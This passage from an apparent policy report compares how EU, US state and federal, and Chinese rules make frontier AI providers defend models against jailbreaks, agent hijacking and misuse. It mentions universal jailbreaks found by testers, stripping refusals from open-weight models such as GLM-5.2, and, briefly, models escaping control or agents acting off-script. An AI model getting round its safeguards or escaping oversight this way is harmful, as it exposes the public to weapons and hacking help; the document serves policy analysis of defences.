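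A fixed number in the law could quickly become outdated because attackers keep improving. A model that met a requirement to withstand seven hours of attack in 2025 might be broken in minutes by an automated attack a year later. A provider could also meet a limit on successful attacks by making its model refuse every biology question. The Act's vague wording lets the standard rise as defences improve, provided that somebody measures them.

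The Commission could measure models' adversarial robustness itself. An implementing regulation, in force since 10 August 2026 and reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, sets out how providers must give the Commission access to a model and how it appoints independent experts to help. The AI Office could run the same attacks on every leading model, as FAR.AI did, without needing a new law, and the results would be evidence of which providers had fallen behind.

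The AI Office may not have enough staff to enforce these duties. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when enforcement began. The chairs of the safety chapter had recommended 100 for the AI Office's safety unit. In May 2026, The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reported that regulators depended on the labs' goodwill for access to models. The Commission can now demand access, but testing Anthropic's Mythos still took months because of American export controls, and an EU official told AFP that this could happen again.

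The complaint routes also serve a provider's customers better than the public. A company that builds on a model can formally complain to the Commission that the provider has breached its duties, and the provider's own staff can report concerns anonymously. The public complaints tool doesn't cover model providers' duties, as Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) explains. The people most likely to be harmed by a jailbreak therefore have no comparable channel, although the Commission can still investigate on its own initiative.

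Critics worry that these duties will burden small developers, which is more likely in the future than now. Developers below the threshold don't have to pay for adversarial testing, and those that have spent $30 million or more on training can usually afford some. The chapter also allows simpler compliance for small and medium-sized companies. But if training costs fall and the threshold stays the same, small companies will have to meet duties designed for a few very large ones, and much of the cost of a testing programme is fixed. Raising the threshold would relieve them, but it would also exempt more models that are cheap to train and good at hacking. A test of capabilities would better separate these models from less capable ones, but someone would have to run it on many more models.

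The Act is weakest once a dangerous model's weights are public. Regnier said in September 2026 that the Commission can "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). Such an order could end access to a closed model across the EU within hours. If the model is open-weight, the Commission could order the developer to stop distributing it in Europe and perhaps press hosting companies to remove it, but it can't delete the copies on private computers. It could still fine the developer, which might make the company more careful about its next release.

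## American and Chinese rules

The EU requires providers of the most capable models to test them against attack. The three American states with laws on such models require less of large developers, who must publish a safety plan and follow it. China tests models before public release, but mainly for the content they produce for people in China. Neither the American nor the Chinese rules cover most of the open-weight models that people download elsewhere.

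### Three states, one threshold

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) came first. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) then rewrote that state's RAISE Act to resemble SB 53, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) added audits. All three define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting any later fine-tuning by the developer. Most duties apply only to large frontier developers, whose revenue, combined with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

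Such a developer must publish a framework that explains how it decides whether a model could cause a catastrophe, what mitigations it applies, and how it uses outsiders to check that the mitigations work. It must also publish a summary of its risk assessments when it releases a model.

California passed two further laws in September 2026. The first, whose text GovBuddy reproduces in *SB 813* (2026), lets the state designate organisations competent to assess AI risks. The second creates a register of AI auditors, according to the official digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026).

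| Law | Who is covered | Main duty | Maximum penalty | Robustness to attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Developers above 10^26 operations; most duties start above $500 million in revenue | Publish and follow a framework; report incidents within 15 days | $1 million per violation | Only what the framework promises |
| RAISE Act (New York, from 1 January 2027) | Same thresholds, for models developed, deployed or operating in the state | Publish and follow a framework; report incidents within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | Only what the framework promises |
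| SB 315 (Illinois) | Same thresholds | Framework and yearly independent audit from 2028; report incidents within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | Only what the framework promises; the auditor checks compliance |
| SB 813 (California) | Auditors that want state designation; no size threshold | Meet criteria that the state must set by 2028 | Loss of designation | No required test |
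| AB 1405 (California) | AI auditors; no size threshold | Register from 2029 and stay independent | Removal from the register and referral to the Attorney General | No required test |

None of the five laws mentions jailbreaks or sets a maximum attack success rate. But under the three state frontier laws, a large developer that breaks its own framework can be fined. Because a specific promise, such as withstanding a week of expert attack, is much easier to enforce than a promise of "appropriate safeguards", cautious lawyers have a reason to keep the framework vague.

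The laws also forbid materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempt honest and reasonable mistakes. A provider might break this rule if it advertised strong safeguards against biological misuse while knowing of a jailbreak that bypassed them.

New York's legislature passed a bill in June 2025 that would have barred large developers from releasing models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the rewrite dropped this ban. The state's new AI office can still ask developers for more information than the statute lists, so it might be able to require them to publish attack test results.

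### Which attacks count

The three laws share a narrow definition of catastrophic risk. A single incident must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, acted criminally without meaningful human oversight, or escaped its developer's or user's control.

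A jailbreak that helps someone make a pathogen fits this definition. A jailbreak that gets a model to write an exploit probably doesn't fit if a human criminal then directs the attack. Nearly every hijacking also falls outside the definition, because a stolen login code rarely causes a billion dollars in damage. The state laws cover jailbreaks for weapons but leave out much of the hacking that FAR.AI and AISI also test for.

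The definition has a well-drafted exception for information that is already public, which applies only if the source is something "other than a foundation model". A developer therefore can't excuse a dangerous answer by pointing out that a rival's chatbot would have given it too, which removes one argument for defending its model no better than the weakest competitor does.

Under California's rules, a jailbreak that has harmed nobody isn't a reportable incident, so Google and SpaceXAI would not have had to report the hundreds of universal jailbreaks that FAR.AI found for their models. The state would learn of a jailbreak only after it had caused harm, too late for a patch to prevent that harm.

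### What an auditor would check

Illinois is the only one of the three states to require independent audits (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). The auditor must employ or contract with people who have technical expertise in frontier models, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The developer must give the auditor unredacted documents, then publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days.

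The auditor determines whether the developer has substantially complied with the law. Suppose a framework promises a yearly attack by outside experts but sets no minimum time for the model to resist. If the experts break the model in ten minutes, and the company records and reviews the result as promised, the company could pass the audit with a badly defended model. The published report might still embarrass the company if the ten-minute result isn't redacted.

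SB 813 gives companies a reason to hire an auditor, though it doesn't require them to. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, a court can consider an audit done to a standard identified under the law, though the audit doesn't settle the case. A provider that fears a negligence claim may pay for one. How much the audit improves the provider's defences against attacks depends on whether the audit criteria include any attacks. The state has until 2028 to write those criteria.

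The fines alone would hardly change a provider's spending. In the earlier Gordon–Loeb example, the provider that bore a tenth of a $100 million loss spent about $1.24 million on defence. If each successful attack also brought a $1 million fine, it would spend about $1.35 million, and with a $3 million fine, about $1.55 million. These figures overstate the effect, because the states fine providers for paperwork failures and broken promises, and an attack may involve neither. A public lawsuit by a state attorney general could well cost a provider more than the fine.

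### Who falls inside the thresholds

The laws still apply to developers who publish their models' weights. They count a model as deployed when the developer makes it available for "use, modification, copying", which includes offering it for download. The laws also cover foreign developers. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* concludes that they apply to any frontier developer whose models people in those states can use.

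The computing threshold excludes far more developers. DeepSeek's V3 uses 37 billion parameters per token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the formula used in earlier sections, its training took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a thirtieth of the 10^26 threshold. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, one of the largest American open-weight models, took about 3.8 × 10^25, also well below the threshold. At the computing prices assumed in the EU section, 10^26 operations would cost $300 million to $400 million.

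The duties apply only to frontier models, so a rich company's smaller models are also exempt. OpenAI easily passes the revenue test, but its gpt-oss-120b is far too small to be a frontier model.

Z.ai's 2025 revenue was $105 million, about a fifth of the $500 million required to count as a large developer under SB 315. If its revenue kept doubling every year, as in CAISI's figures, it would first pass that threshold in 2028, with $840 million. Z.ai would then become a large developer at the start of 2029 and owe its first Illinois audit about 90 days later, but only if it had also trained a model using more than 10^26 operations.

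If Z.ai trained such a model sooner, it would be an ordinary frontier developer and would have to publish basic facts about the model, report critical incidents and avoid misleading statements. But the main penalty clauses in all three states name only large frontier developers, so Z.ai could ignore these duties without risking those fines.

The affiliate rule matters more for other Chinese developers. All of Alibaba's revenue counts for its Qwen models, so only the computing threshold exempts them. DeepSeek would have to add the revenue of High-Flyer, the hedge fund its founder also controls.

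These exclusions are deliberate. The California Legislature wanted to avoid burdening small companies behind the frontier, but acknowledged that their models may one day pose a catastrophic risk that needs a new law. GLM-5.2 makes the need for such a law a more pressing question, because it matched the hacking ability of a leading American model within months. More models will pass the threshold as training gets cheaper. Crowell & Moring cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030, up from a handful now.

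### What Washington can compel

The federal government can ask for better safeguards in many ways but has few ways to require them. CAISI tests models under voluntary agreements, the first of which OpenAI and Anthropic signed in August 2024. It can't order a company to submit a model, delay a release or fix a weakness. When the government forced Anthropic to act on a bypass of Fable 5's safeguards, it used export controls.

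In August 2026 the White House completed a framework for testing the hacking abilities of advanced American models, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). Participation is voluntary, and testing what a model can do doesn't show how hard its safeguards are to break. The following month, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026) reported that the government had not published the framework, so outsiders couldn't tell what the companies had agreed to.

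CAISI has since become CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and its independence is in doubt. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that the White House recently asked the center's officials to report informally to a White House office. *U.S. AI Safety Center CAISSI Halts Public Research Amid Leadership Void*, from the news aggregator Head Topics, says that the center has no permanent director and has stopped publishing its regular assessments. It gives the center's yearly budget as $10 million, the same as the cost of the illustrative defence programme for a single provider in the section on Anthropic's classifiers.

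The center still contributes to some public research. In October it helped produce a benchmark of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that about 30 frontier models mostly answered even the questions they identified as dual-use. The benchmark's developers found that the models were no more likely to refuse as the risk rose and the benefit fell. These results are useful evidence about refusal training, but the benchmark doesn't test jailbreaks or require any provider to improve its models.

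The center also worked with two other federal agencies to write ten voluntary practices for handling incidents in which AI agents act without instruction. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that an action caused by prompt injection counts as instructed, so the practices don't directly address hijackings. Some of their advice, such as giving agents few permissions, would still limit the damage from a hijacking.

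On 29 September, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the Associated Press describes as an agreement to "self-police". The companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, but the accord itself doesn't make these promises enforceable in court. Days later, Trump chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new Super Intelligence Force. According to the aggregator, the administration hasn't said how it will check that the companies keep their promises.

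The Federal Trade Commission has stronger powers. On 30 September one of its officials confirmed to Reuters that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. The commission can demand documents and sworn answers, and can sue a company for unfair or deceptive practices. If a provider publicly promised an outside audit under the accord and never had one, the commission might treat that as deception. It would have more trouble suing a company that admits its safeguards are weak. An inquiry also imposes no new duties until it leads to an order or a settlement.

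Government buyers could require tests against jailbreaks, as FAR.AI wants, but procurement rules have had other aims. An executive order from July 2025 requires language models bought by federal agencies to be truthful and politically neutral. Texas, New York and Virginia banned DeepSeek from government devices in early 2025, mostly over fears about data and foreign influence, and Congress later told the Pentagon to remove DeepSeek's models from its systems. These bans depend on who made the model rather than how well it resists jailbreaks, and they don't apply to private companies.

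### What Chinese law makes providers defend

China controls the release of chatbots much more tightly than the United States does. Under its 2023 *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, a company whose public service could influence opinion must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm. Providers must stop their models from producing illegal content, retrain any model that produces it, and act against users who break the law. Regulators can suspend a service that fails to comply, which threatens a provider far more than a $1 million fine.

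TC260-003, a technical document from February 2024, sets out what the assessment involves. It lists 31 risks in five groups. The first group covers content that violates "core socialist values", including calls to overthrow the state or divide the country, as well as terrorism, violence and pornography. The others cover discrimination, commercial violations, harm to individuals' rights, and inaccuracy in sensitive services such as medical advice. A national standard, GB/T 45654, has since built on the document.

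The provider tests its model on three sets of questions:

| Test | Minimum sample | Required result |
|---|---|---|
| Questions covering all 31 risks | 1,000 | At least 90% acceptable answers |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 | At most 5% refused |

FAR.AI's leaderboard lacks the third test, which stops a provider from passing by refusing everything. The test includes questions about China's political system, history and culture. But the results cover only a fixed set of questions. The document doesn't require a model to withstand attacks for any set number of hours or attempts, so a provider could pass with a model that fails as soon as someone uses a known jailbreak.

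The document also tells providers to screen what users type, with keywords or classifiers, and to suspend people who repeatedly try to get illegal content. These are two layers of the defence described in the first section. A Chinese company with a registered chatbot must therefore already have an input filter and some account monitoring. It could build on these to block known jailbreaks for weapons, though that would take expertise and testing.

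### Weapons and hacking in newer frameworks

The 2024 document does urge providers to watch for models that could help people write malware or make biological or chemical weapons, but it includes no test for this. Chinese institutions have since written more about such misuse. The *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, published in September 2025 under the guidance of China's internet regulator, warns that models could spread knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. It also discusses the risks of open models, but it is guidance and carries no penalties.

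Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, published a more detailed *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* in July 2025. It resembles the frameworks of American developers. A model that crosses a "yellow line" needs stronger safeguards, and one that crosses a "red line" should not be released. In an accompanying study, the laboratory's researchers found no model past a red line, but they couldn't rule out that most had crossed the yellow line for biological and chemical risks. They found no model past the yellow line for hacking, but the study predates GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3.

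Companies have made promises too. Z.ai, then called Zhipu, signed the international Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul in May 2024. That December, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed domestic commitments that included testing their models by attacking them. DeepSeek's later results show that signing such commitments guarantees little.

### Political content against misuse

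These rules make it plausible that Chinese developers spend their safety budgets on political content and neglect misuse, and one American evaluation seems to show this. NIST reports that DeepSeek's models repeated inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives four times as often as American models did. In the same evaluation, even the most secure DeepSeek model complied with 94% of malicious requests after a jailbreak.

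The two figures don't show how DeepSeek divided its budget, though. A model can pick up official narratives from Chinese text even if nobody paid to train it to repeat them. The tests also differ, because the 94% comes from an attack, while the count of narratives measures what the model says about politics. A fair comparison would use the same jailbreaks on forbidden political questions and on requests about weapons. If DeepSeek had invested heavily in political controls alone, the jailbreaks should work less often on the political questions.

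Once a model's weights are public, other developers can undo its political training, just as they can undo other refusal training. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity released a version of DeepSeek's R1 that it had retrained to answer questions that Chinese censors restrict. DeepSeek's strongest political controls are probably the filters around its own service. The company needs these filters for registration, but they are not part of the model that people download.

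Other evaluations fit the suggestion poorly. DeepSeek-V4-Pro complied with FAR.AI's harmful requests only when the testers used jailbreaks, so DeepSeek had trained it to refuse misuse but not to resist jailbreaks. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 resisted public jailbreaks better, and since Z.ai and DeepSeek operate under the same content rules, those rules can't explain the difference.

The Chinese companies' own assurances don't settle the question, because they include no spending figures. The evidence best supports the narrower conclusion that Chinese law makes content controls a condition of doing business but leaves developers responsible for most of the defence against jailbreaks that seek help with weapons or hacking.

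### A cheap model downloaded abroad

Suppose a software company in Kenya downloads GLM-5.2 to run its customer-service agent. Z.ai's revenue is too low to trigger the main duties under the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois. The website that hosts the weights has no duties under those laws either, because they cover whoever trained the model. The White House accord is only a moral commitment, and it applies only to its signatories.

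China's interim measures apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. They exempt companies that develop a model without offering it there, and they don't regulate the Kenyan company's copy. If Z.ai runs a registered chatbot on the same model in mainland China, the chatbot must have the required filters. The downloaded model has whatever refusals Z.ai trained into the weights, and the Kenyan company decides whether to add other safeguards.

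An attacker in the same city can download the same model file, remove the model's refusals and ask it for an exploit. Kenyan law can punish the attack afterwards if the police identify the attacker. Neither Beijing nor any of the three American states would have required Z.ai to test how easily that copy could be adapted for crime.
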